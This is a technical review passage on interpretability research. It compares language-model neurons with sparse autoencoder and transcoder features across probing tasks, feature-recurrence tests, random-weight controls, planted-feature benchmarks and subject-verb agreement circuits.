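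Neurons beat learned dictionaries on sparse probing across 113 datasets, the most reliable measure in the audit. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two in nine pairings across the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With only the single best unit, neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.883 and a transcoder averaged 0.843. In each of the nine pairings, neurons won 70 to 87 tasks and dictionaries won 6 to 18. With 16 units, the neurons' lead in AUC shrank to between 0.012 and 0.031.

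However, these neurons seem not to have been pruned, so a classifier could use small activations that a sparse feature would have set to zero. In Ye's tests, pruning worsened the neurons' score by 0.059 on a similar measure. The result for these neurons is strong evidence that individual neurons carry a lot of information about familiar concepts, but weaker evidence about how neurons perform at equal $L_0$.

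### A blind rating of 200 units

Ye and colleagues also had one of the paper's authors rate 200 units from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B without knowing where each came from. For each unit, the rater saw the ten texts that activated it most and decided whether it tracked a surface pattern such as a particular word, a broader concept, or no clear pattern.

| Source (50 units each) | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
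|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The transcoder had the most units with a clear pattern, 27 of 50 compared with 18 of 50 for the top ten neurons. The standard error of that difference is about 10 percentage points, so the 18-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Most of the gap comes from surface patterns. The counts for concepts are close together, but a real difference of 10 points or more could easily go undetected with samples this small.

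The rater also guessed the source of each unit. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy was 86% for the unpruned neurons, whose activations had a recognisable range of sizes, but 28% for the top ten neurons, 18% for the transcoder and 13% for the SAE. The rating covered only the strongest examples, and in those, pruned neurons looked much like learned features.

### Running the model on its top neurons

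Ameisen et al. (2025) judged neurons much less favourably. They compared cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders and pruned neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and two automated measures of interpretability, trying many cutoffs for the neurons. Both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed the neurons at every trade-off. They also found that stronger neuron activations were easier to interpret, and for some later comparisons they chose the cutoff at which neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest transcoders. This is a reasonable alternative to matching $L_0$, since it shows how much of the model each method captures when the units are similarly interpretable.

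Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced the result on Gemma 3 4B: running the model on its top neurons gave both a high KL divergence and a high FVU. They then added a small trained correction. If $S$ is the set of the $k$ most active neurons, the corrected output is

$$\hat y=W\sum_{i\in S}a_i(x)\,v_i+b=\sum_{i\in S}a_i(x)\,(Wv_i)+b,$$

where $W$ is a square matrix that starts as the identity. This is the correction that gave neurons a lower KL divergence than transcoders despite a higher FVU, and the same pattern appeared in other models. Adding a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output lowered the FVU further but did not lower the KL divergence.

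Some of the error that the correction removes has little to do with the quality of the neurons. Gemma 3 normalizes the output of each MLP layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that this is why the uncorrected neurons had an FVU above 1. Suppose the pruned output has a cosine of $c$ with the full output, and the omitted part is perpendicular to the pruned output. Without normalization, the relative squared error is $1-c^2$. Normalization stretches the pruned output back to full length, which raises the error to $2(1-c)$. For $c=0.4$, the error rises from 0.84 to 1.2. The bias $b$ can also supply any constant vector that the weakly active neurons used to add.

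Ameisen's team used a cutoff, whereas Shabalin and Piotrowski used TopK with a split by sign. Ameisen's team also studied Anthropic's own models, with transcoders of up to 30 million features. But the main difference between the studies is the correction, which makes the neurons' win harder to interpret. On the right-hand side of the formula, the activations are still the model's own, but each output vector $v_i$ has become $Wv_i$, so the corrected layer is partly a proxy. Its training loss also included the KL divergence, the measure on which it beat the transcoders, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct. Giving the transcoders the same correction and training would make the comparison fairer.

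Shabalin and Piotrowski take the disagreement between the two scores to mean that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not matter to the model's behavior. That is plausible, since FVU weights every direction by its variance. But training on KL divergence can also push errors into directions that have little effect on later layers, as it apparently did in end-to-end SAEs. The safer conclusion is that the activations of a few dozen neurons per layer contain most of the information the model needs to predict ordinary text, because a linear map could not recover that information if pruning had removed it.

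Results are mixed for transcoders that weren't trained on KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared replacement scores at an $L_0$ of 10 to 100. Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the pruned neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Comparisons between neurons and transcoders rest on the assumption that the two offer different units. To measure the difference, Ye and colleagues compared the 16,384 decoder directions of the Gemma-2-2B transcoder with the output vectors of the layer's 9,216 neurons. For 66% of the features, the cosine similarity with the closest neuron was below 0.3. It was above 0.9 for only 527 features, or 3.2%. Manual checks of sample pairs supported these thresholds. Pairs below 0.3 almost never had the same meaning, while over 60% of those above 0.9 did.

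Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for the large unmatched group. The transcoder may have split neurons into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the layer does not have. They found that 28% of a sample of unmatched features tracked a concept, so many of these features are at least interpretable, but this does not show which explanation is right.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found much more overlap. They define a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. In most of the 13 public transcoders they examined, these features form a distinct cluster. They are a small part of the dictionary but on average activate more than ten times as often as other features. The figures below are for Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with about 262,000 features per layer.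 The columns for a single layer use a threshold of 0.6, and those for half the model use 0.7.

| Gemma 3 model | Neurons per layer | Share of features, two-thirds of the way up | Share of activations, same layer | Share of activations, first half of the model | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
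| 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

At the single layer, the share of features and the share of activations both rise with model size. Larger models have more neurons to copy while the dictionary stays the same size, which helps explain why the share of features rises. The share of activations shows no steady trend with model size when averaged over the second half of the model. The increase with depth is more general, since 11 of the 13 transcoders had a higher share in the second half than in the first.

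Some features that researchers had studied in detail turn out to be neuron features. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features for tracking position in a line of text followed a single neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the corresponding features in public transcoders, and removing their contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

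### Which features training finds again

If a feature describes something in the original layer, training should find it again from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted features whose encoder and decoder both had a close match in the other run.

| Features in the transcoder | Found again | Neuron features | Both | Neuron features among those found again |
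|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

About 90% of neuron features recurred at each of these sizes. Only about 3% of the other features in the 256,000-feature transcoder recurred, and making the dictionary four times as large added just 1,600 recurring features. Results were similar for SAEs trained on the same layer's output, where 83% of neuron features and 1.2% of the others recurred.

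Shabalin and Piotrowski say in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer, but their appendix reports an important exception. In transcoders that used JumpReLU instead of TopK, about 67,000 features recurred, and only 13,000 features were neuron features. Even if every neuron feature recurred, the other 54,000 recurring features would make up more than a quarter of the non-neuron features that were ever active. The paper doesn't explain these features. They may be real structure that neurons don't capture, which is a good reason not to dismiss every transcoder feature that isn't a copy of a neuron.

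The evidence from initialisation has the same limit. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder directions of features that matched neurons ended up nearly perpendicular to their random starting directions. Other features moved much less, with a median cosine of 0.48 between their starting and final directions, which suggests that their directions are partly arbitrary. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most features that were still active had moved a long way, whether or not they matched neurons.

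Training only loosely determines the encoders' directions, so the starting point matters. When the encoders started from random directions, 11% of features had an encoder with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron. When they started from the neurons' own directions, 92% did, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. The number of neuron features is therefore partly a result of the training setup, and a high count after a neuron start would not be evidence that neurons are the natural units.

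### Why the overlap counts differ

Ye's figure of 3.2% is largely compatible with Shabalin and Piotrowski's figure of 50% or more, because the first is a share of features and the second is a share of activations. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were 7.2% of the dictionary but 53% of activations. Which figure matters depends on what a researcher is doing. One who examines a typical late-layer token will often be looking at copies of neurons, while one who searches the dictionary for a rare concept will mostly be looking at other features.

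The thresholds account for more of the gap. Ye's limits of 0.3 and 0.9 leave 31% of the transcoder's features in between, and those above 0.7 could count as neuron features under the other definition. Ye and colleagues also looked at a middle layer, while neuron features are most common in later layers. They did not flip signs, so a feature that copies a neuron's negative activations would have a cosine near −1 and count as unmatched. If copies of both signs are equally common, this alone would leave half of them uncounted.

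In a 32,000-feature transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, 56% of neurons had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with their own, ignoring sign, compared with 5.7% in Ye's analysis. Differences in models, layers and dictionary sizes may explain the gap, but another possible cause is the normalization after the MLP layer. Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3 predict the normalized output, so Shabalin and Piotrowski undo the layer's learned scaling before comparing directions. Gemma 2 also normalizes its MLP outputs. If its transcoder needs the same adjustment and Ye's comparison lacked it, Ye's cosines would be too low.

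Ye's test is too lenient in one respect, because it compares only decoders, and two units can write nearly the same vector in response to different inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski took feature-neuron pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.8 and used the neuron's activation to predict when the feature would fire. When the encoders also matched closely, the prediction was almost perfect. When the encoder cosine was between 0.3 and 0.5, the median AUC was only about 0.61 (0.5 is chance).

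### What learned features add

Transcoders have their clearest advantage over neurons in detecting common two-word phrases such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski built 1,500 tests in which a classifier had to distinguish a phrase from text containing only one of its words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single transcoder feature had an average AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.891 for the best single neuron. With eight features or eight neurons, the scores were 0.996 and 0.991, which look about equal.

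For each phrase, the researchers took the best single unit from the first six layers and looked at the text that activated it most. That text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. The neurons therefore helped the classifier without representing the phrase in a way a reader would recognise. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that the same could be true of many of the neurons' wins on the 113 probing tasks.

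The transcoder's advantage here depends on its training. In Qwen 3 4B, a plain TopK transcoder passed the check for only 2.6% of phrases, while one trained with a Matryoshka loss passed for 21.7%, although their AUCs were about the same. The Matryoshka loss requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the output without the rest. A transcoder may also add less in a model with many more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which divides its MLP layers into many specialised blocks and uses a few of them per token, the neurons passed for 20.1% of phrases.

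Learned features also keep their meaning over a wider range of activations. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked it to assign a further excerpt to one of the two. When the excerpts came from each unit's strongest activations, the model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When they came from the whole range, its scores dropped noticeably more for neurons. This helps reconcile Ye's blind rating, which used only the strongest examples, with the lower automated interpretability of the full layer. A label based on a neuron's top examples may therefore be wrong for most of the tokens that activate it.

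A transcoder can sometimes separate the meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons each, including some that respond only to red. Among the cases where one of these neurons fires, those that also activate the "red" feature form a separate cluster. This is a single example, but it is what one would expect if the layer stores "red" as a pattern across several neurons, which is the situation SAEs and transcoders were designed for.

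## Tests with random weights and with known features

Neurons provide a baseline for learned features, but similar scores mean little if almost anything would score well. Two kinds of experiment address this problem. A random control replaces something the SAE should depend on with random numbers, to measure the score possible when there is little or nothing to find. In a known-answer test, the researcher builds artificial activations from chosen features, trains an SAE on them and counts how many of the features it finds.

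Bayes' rule shows what each kind contributes. Let $F$ mean that an SAE has found the model's features, and $S$ that it gets a high score. Then

$$\frac{P(F\mid S)}{P(\text{not }F\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid F)}{P(S\mid\text{not }F)}\times\frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)} .$$

A random control estimates $P(S\mid\text{not }F)$. If random SAEs nearly always score well, a high score is hardly evidence that an SAE has found anything, but it isn't evidence of failure either, because an SAE that had found every feature would also score well. A known-answer test can estimate both $P(S\mid F)$ and $P(S\mid\text{not }F)$, but only for data like the artificial data used in the test.

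A control is informative only about what it randomizes:

| Control | What is random | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained language model | The language model's weights | The text, the architecture and the SAE's training |
| Noise input | The vector for each token, redrawn at every occurrence | The language model's trained weights |
| Shuffled activations | Which coordinate values occur together | The distribution of each coordinate |
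| SAE with random parts | The SAE's encoder or decoder | The trained language model and the rest of the SAE |

The random MLP layer that explained all of its own variance was not a control in this sense, because no proxy had to learn anything. A good control should also resemble the SAE in ways that affect the score but are not under test. For example, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) pairs each SAE feature with a control that is active equally often. It also selects features on one set of texts and judges them on another.

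### SAEs trained on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three random versions of each model. The first was the model before training. For the other two, they redrew the weight matrices from a normal distribution with the trained matrices' mean and variance. They also redrew the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, in one of these two versions and kept the trained embeddings in the other. Finally, they ran the trained model on noise, so that the same token had a different vector each time it occurred.

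They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of every version and scored 100 features from each SAE on automated interpretability. In many settings, SAEs for random models scored about as well as SAEs for trained models on both interpretability and explained variance. The noise-input control scored near chance on interpretability and often far lower on explained variance. Loss recovered did not help distinguish trained from random models, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

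An untrained model can contain something to interpret because text is already sparse. Only one of about 50,000 possible tokens occurs at each position, and random weights do not erase which one it is. Suppose an input has the form $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a mostly zero list of activations and the columns of $D$ are the corresponding directions. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)\,z,$$

which has the same sparse activations along new directions. Random networks may also create structure of their own. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, the outputs of a random two-layer network allowed nearly as sparse a code when the inputs were pure noise as when they were built from sparse features. The experiments do not settle which effect matters more in transformers.

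Commenters in a LessWrong thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, suggested that the scores are similar because SAEs for random models still learn features that respond to a single token, and "activates on this token" is the easiest description to test. The examples that Heap's team printed fit this explanation, with features from random models that respond to "trainers", "papers", "small" or "tasks". The dictionary sizes are also consistent with it. The interpretability gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models, and the SAEs for the smallest Pythia model had about 33,000 features, while those for the largest had about 262,000, five times the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

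The thread also points out that Bricken and colleagues had run this control on a one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-token features in their random model but could not make sense of most of the others, and they concluded that training had added structure beyond the distribution of tokens.

One measure used by Heap and colleagues did separate trained from random models. For each feature, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples. The entropy

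$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

is zero for a feature that responds to one token and $\ln 10\approx2.3$ for one that responds equally to ten. In trained models, average entropy rose with depth. In random models it was usually lower, and features did not grow more complex in later layers. High entropy alone is not a good sign, since the noise-input control had plenty of it. The telling features were those with both high entropy and accurate descriptions, which appeared in the trained model but not in the random ones.

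These results undermine average interpretability scores as evidence of learned computation, but SAEs may still find more in trained models than in random ones, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. They cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Chess concepts such as a knight fork do not correspond to single tokens, so they are harder to pick up from the input alone.

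Researchers can also test whether features recur when they retrain the SAE. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) applied this test to a transformer that classifies particle jets. SAEs for the untrained transformer had an FVU of 0.6% to 3.7%, comparable to or lower than that of SAEs for the trained one, but at most 4.8% of their features recurred. With shuffled activations, however, up to 32% recurred, because features that lie along single coordinates are easy to find again. Recurrence therefore helps rule out arbitrary features, but it does not prove that a feature reflects something the model learned.

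### Planting the features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions $f_i$ of length one:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i .$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features are active in each sample. In one setting, all features are equally common. In the other, their frequencies range from about one sample in 316,000 to one in 16, which is closer to what researchers see in real SAEs. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target $L_0$ of 20, so their size and sparsity matched those of the planted features. A planted feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

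| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varying frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 3 features (0.1%) | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 3 features (0.1%) | 7% |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of samples, so the number of active features can vary between samples. When frequencies varied, Matryoshka SAEs also recovered between 7% and 9%, so three of the four designs failed. The paper's February 2026 abstract gave the 9% figure for SAEs in general, but a later version limits the claim to these three designs.

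The BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance in the equal-frequency setting and 71% in the other setting. A rough calculation shows how an SAE can explain this much variance with almost none of the right directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Doing this 20 times leaves $0.88^{20}\approx 8\%$ of the original squared length. An entirely wrong dictionary could therefore explain around 90% of the variance if the search for the best 20 directions were good enough.

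The 9% result is less serious than the 0.1% result because, when feature frequencies varied, the SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. If BatchTopK found exactly the most common 9%, each of those features would be active in at least one sample in 39, and together they would account for about 59% of all activations. The most common 43% would account for nearly 99%. Counting every planted feature equally is the right measure for a researcher looking for rare concepts, but it understates how much of a typical activation the SAE describes correctly.

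Real features may differ from the planted ones, which are independent. Real features occur together, and some are special cases of others. Korznikov and colleagues argue that independence makes the task easier, so a more realistic test could only be harder. But their data may be harder than real activations in another way, because the planted features interfere with one another more. The data have one active feature for every five dimensions, while an SAE with 160 active features on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has one for every 14. Still, TopK's 99.9% shows that the task was solvable.

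The ranking was similar on more realistic data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a benchmark with correlated features, hierarchy and superposition. It has 16,384 features, two-thirds of them arranged in trees where a feature can be active only if its parent is. Korznikov's team ran their four designs on it and averaged each planted feature's cosine similarity with its closest learned direction.

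| SAE type | Explained variance, 20 active | Average similarity, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Average similarity, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

With 20 active features, SAEs that reconstructed better also recovered the planted features better. With 100 active features, BatchTopK explained about as much variance as TopK had with 20, but its learned features were much less similar to the planted ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a sharper conflict between reconstruction and recovery in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time in a more flexible search. These SAEs used interference between features to improve reconstruction without learning the planted features.

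Data with known features can also test the other measures. Using the same benchmark, Chanin found that sparse probing scores rise with recovery but level off too early, so an SAE can score almost perfectly even when its learned directions are quite inaccurate. When a classifier could use 16 SAE features to detect one planted feature, its accuracy was above 99% for almost every SAE, yet the average similarity between learned directions and their planted counterparts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

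### SAEs with random parts

On real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, and only the encoder learns which of them to use.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random initial directions, so random projections largely determine what activates each feature. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
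- The softly frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

All the SAEs were trained on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, which have about 74,000 features, 160 of them active per token. The editing score is the average of the RAVEL cause and isolation scores.

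| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best feature | Probing, best five | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing figure comes from the frozen-decoder baseline, and the other two come from the softly frozen one. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance and in 41 of 60 on single-feature probing and editing. Because each SAE had only three runs, the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence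 that the baselines do as well.

The editing scores should also be compared with the score of an edit that changes nothing, which gets 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, for an average of 0.5. The trained SAE achieved 44% of the possible improvement over 0.5, the softly frozen decoder 46%, the frozen encoder 28% and the frozen decoder 11%. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored only 0.512, so the baselines' similar scores there are almost no evidence about the quality of its features.

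The right baseline also depends on the test. Interpretability and probing scores do not depend on the decoder, so the frozen encoder is the stricter control for them. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Editing depends on the directions a feature writes, and the frozen decoder lost most of the trained SAE's advantage over doing nothing. When matched to the tests in this way, the controls separate random from learned parts better than the abstract suggests, though the gap in single-feature probing is still only about 0.08.

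### How random is a softly frozen decoder?

The softly frozen decoder produced the most striking results, but it is far from fully random. A direction at the limit of the constraint has the form

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose $u$ freely, so $d$ can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with something the model represents. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder has no constraint at all, so the feature could activate exactly when $u$ is present.

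Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that the decoder can reach any given true direction is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match with that direction but not a similarity of 0.6, which may be enough for a probe or an edit.

The objection does not explain everything. A direction with a similarity of 0.6 to its target can supply only 36% of the target's squared length on its own, but the softly frozen SAE explained 78.5% of the variance, so it must be combining features. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the free part of each direction from 0.6 to 0.31, yet explained variance was still 0.691 and the editing score was 0.681. Ordinary training may not need to move the decoder far either. In a JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points, and it finished at 0.86.

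A fully random dictionary can carry information too. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and a probe selects the ones that correlate best. A good probing score shows that the information is available but doesn't show that the SAE divides it up as the model does.

Harder tasks can separate learned features from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used features to match equivalent terms in different databases, giving more weight to rare features. On three biomedical tests, a trained SAE beat a random encoder with the same number of features by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 when the correct match always comes first. The random features did worse than the original activations. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE. The random encoder matched the SAE's average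 number of active features but not their distribution, and 11% of the random features were never active in the sample used to set the threshold.

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing their scores on each measure separately. The baselines are imperfect but still useful, because a probing score of 0.72 is much less impressive against a baseline's 0.64 than against the 0.50 of random guessing.

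### A language model with known neurons

Artificial activations involve no language, and real language models have no answer key. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, combine the two by training a small language model whose MLP layers are sparse by design:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)).$$

The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. In the version studied, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, at most eight of which are active on each token, so every MLP output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. The neurons are fairly easy to interpret, with an automated interpretability score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss.

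The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features. For every neuron, they found the learned decoder direction most similar to the neuron's output vector, then averaged the similarities. Random directions would give an average of about 0.23.

| Sparsity rule | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
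| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder had a lower normalized squared error than the SAE in every comparison. This was despite the test suiting the SAE in one respect, since the outputs are sparse sums of 8,192 fixed vectors and the SAE is large enough to represent all of them. Korznikov and colleagues add that the transcoder has the harder task, because the SAE receives as input the same vector it has to produce.

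However, the transcoder has advantages of its own. Its input determines exactly which neurons are active, and a single linear projection followed by TopK can find them. The SAE has to infer the active neurons from their combined output, where up to eight vectors overlap in a 256-dimensional space. With eight active features, the TopK transcoder can also copy the layer's formula exactly. The gap persists under the other sparsity rules, which remove this last advantage, so matching the formula cannot fully explain it.

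Even here, a low error did not guarantee full recovery. The transcoder's error was about 1%, and an exact solution was available to it, but its average similarity was 0.709. Its encoder directions matched the neurons' input directions less well, at 0.564, so some features may respond to somewhat different inputs from the neurons they resemble.

The test treats neurons as the right answer, which is reasonable when the question is what this layer computes. But if the layer spreads a concept over several neurons, a proxy that found the concept would lose points. Ordinary models spread concepts this way more, and their layers have no short list of active neurons to recover. To move closer to that case, the same researchers trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the new layer drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, often with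 unrelated meanings. A proxy trained on this layer would have to recover known features that were learned from real text and are in superposition.

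## Tests on circuits and interventions

Most of the tests so far score a layer or a whole dictionary at once. Researchers often want to use features to explain how a model produces one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are". The explanation is usually a circuit, a small set of units and the connections through which they influence one another and the output. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron or feature at two token positions as two nodes of the circuit, since it may matter at only one of them.

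### Scoring a circuit

Testing a circuit requires a numerical measure of the behaviour. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should continue with "have", not "has". Language models give every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The logit of "have" minus the logit of "has", written $m$, measures how strongly the model prefers the right verb.

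Arora and colleagues compare $m$ in four runs. The unaltered model gives $m(M)$. Fixing every node at its average over a set of texts gives $m(\varnothing)$. For $m(C)$ they fix only the nodes outside the circuit $C$, and for $m(\bar C)$ only the nodes inside it. With each $m$ averaged over the test sentences, the two scores are

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

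Suppose the logit difference is 5 for the full model, 1 for the fully ablated model, 4.6 for the circuit alone, and 1.4 for the model without the circuit. Faithfulness is $3.6/4=0.9$ and completeness is $0.4/4=0.1$. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

Both scores are needed because units can back each other up. Take a behaviour that depends on two units, A and B:

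| What the behaviour needs | Circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | A | 1 | 1 |
| Both A and B | A | 0 | 0 |
| Either or both | A and B | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, A alone is enough to preserve the behaviour, but removing A does not disrupt it because B takes over. A faithfulness test alone would not reveal that the circuit leaves out half of the mechanism.

A circuit that contains every node gets both scores exactly right, because one run ablates nothing and the other ablates everything. The useful measure is therefore how many units a circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness. If 200 neurons reach the same faithfulness as 200 features, the neurons describe the behaviour as compactly as the features do.

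The measured size of a circuit also depends on how researchers search for it. They can't try every set of 200 units, so they estimate each unit's effect, rank the units and keep the top ones. A poor ranking fills the circuit with units that hardly matter, so the circuit looks larger than necessary even when the units available are good.

### Neurons and SAE features on subject-verb agreement

Arora's team compared neurons with features from Llama Scope SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of sentence from a benchmark by Marks and colleagues. The simplest kind has only a subject, such as "The parents", while others put words between the subject and the verb. Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in grammatical number. For each kind, the team ranked the nodes on 300 pairs and tested the circuits on 40 others.

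Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as neurons. Using the hidden activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. The output is a fixed linear function of those activations, so both descriptions contain the same contribution from the layer, and the gain comes from the choice of units. The hidden activations had more extreme attribution scores, so a few of them accounted for more of the effect. High-scoring output coordinates also clustered in the last two layers, while high-scoring hidden activations were spread more evenly through the model.

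The other choice was the ranking method. With the one that Arora and colleagues tried first, integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. If a node has activation $v$ on the original sentence and $v'$ on its counterpart, its score is

$$(v-v')\times\text{the average slope of } m \text{ as the activation moves from } v' \text{ to } v .$$

Estimating that average took ten backward passes through the model, and such estimates are noisy in deep networks. The alternative, called RelP, takes a single pass. It freezes the attention patterns, the normalization factors and the nonlinear part of each neuron at their values for the sentence, which leaves a much simpler function to differentiate. One correction is necessary. A gated neuron multiplies two projections of its input, $g$ and $u$, and for such a product

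$$x\cdot\nabla(g\,u)=2\,g\,u,$$

so multiplying the gradient by the input would count the neuron twice. RelP halves the gradient at that point.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, closing the gap with the SAEs trained on MLP outputs. These circuits contain less than 0.01% of the model's more than two million neuron nodes on a five-token sentence. Only the ranking had changed, so part of the neurons' apparent weakness came from the search method.

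The comparison favored the SAEs in one respect, because Arora and colleagues followed the benchmark in allowing error terms as nodes. In this model, an SAE's error on one token is a vector with 4,096 coordinates that nobody can interpret, but it counts as only one node in the circuit. A small SAE circuit could therefore get much of its faithfulness from unexplained pieces of the original activations. Scoring the SAE circuits again without their error nodes would show how much the features contribute. Neuron circuits have no error nodes, so their matching the SAEs is a stronger result than it appears from the node counts alone.

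This result covers only one behaviour, and it depends on grammatical number, which is about as simple a property as a model can represent. Attention works normally in every run, including the one that sets the zero point, so the 200 neurons restore what the MLP layers contribute but do not produce the behaviour alone. On Gemma 2, the team describes neurons as competitive with SAE features, a more cautious verdict than for Llama. A small set of neurons may also be hard to interpret. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

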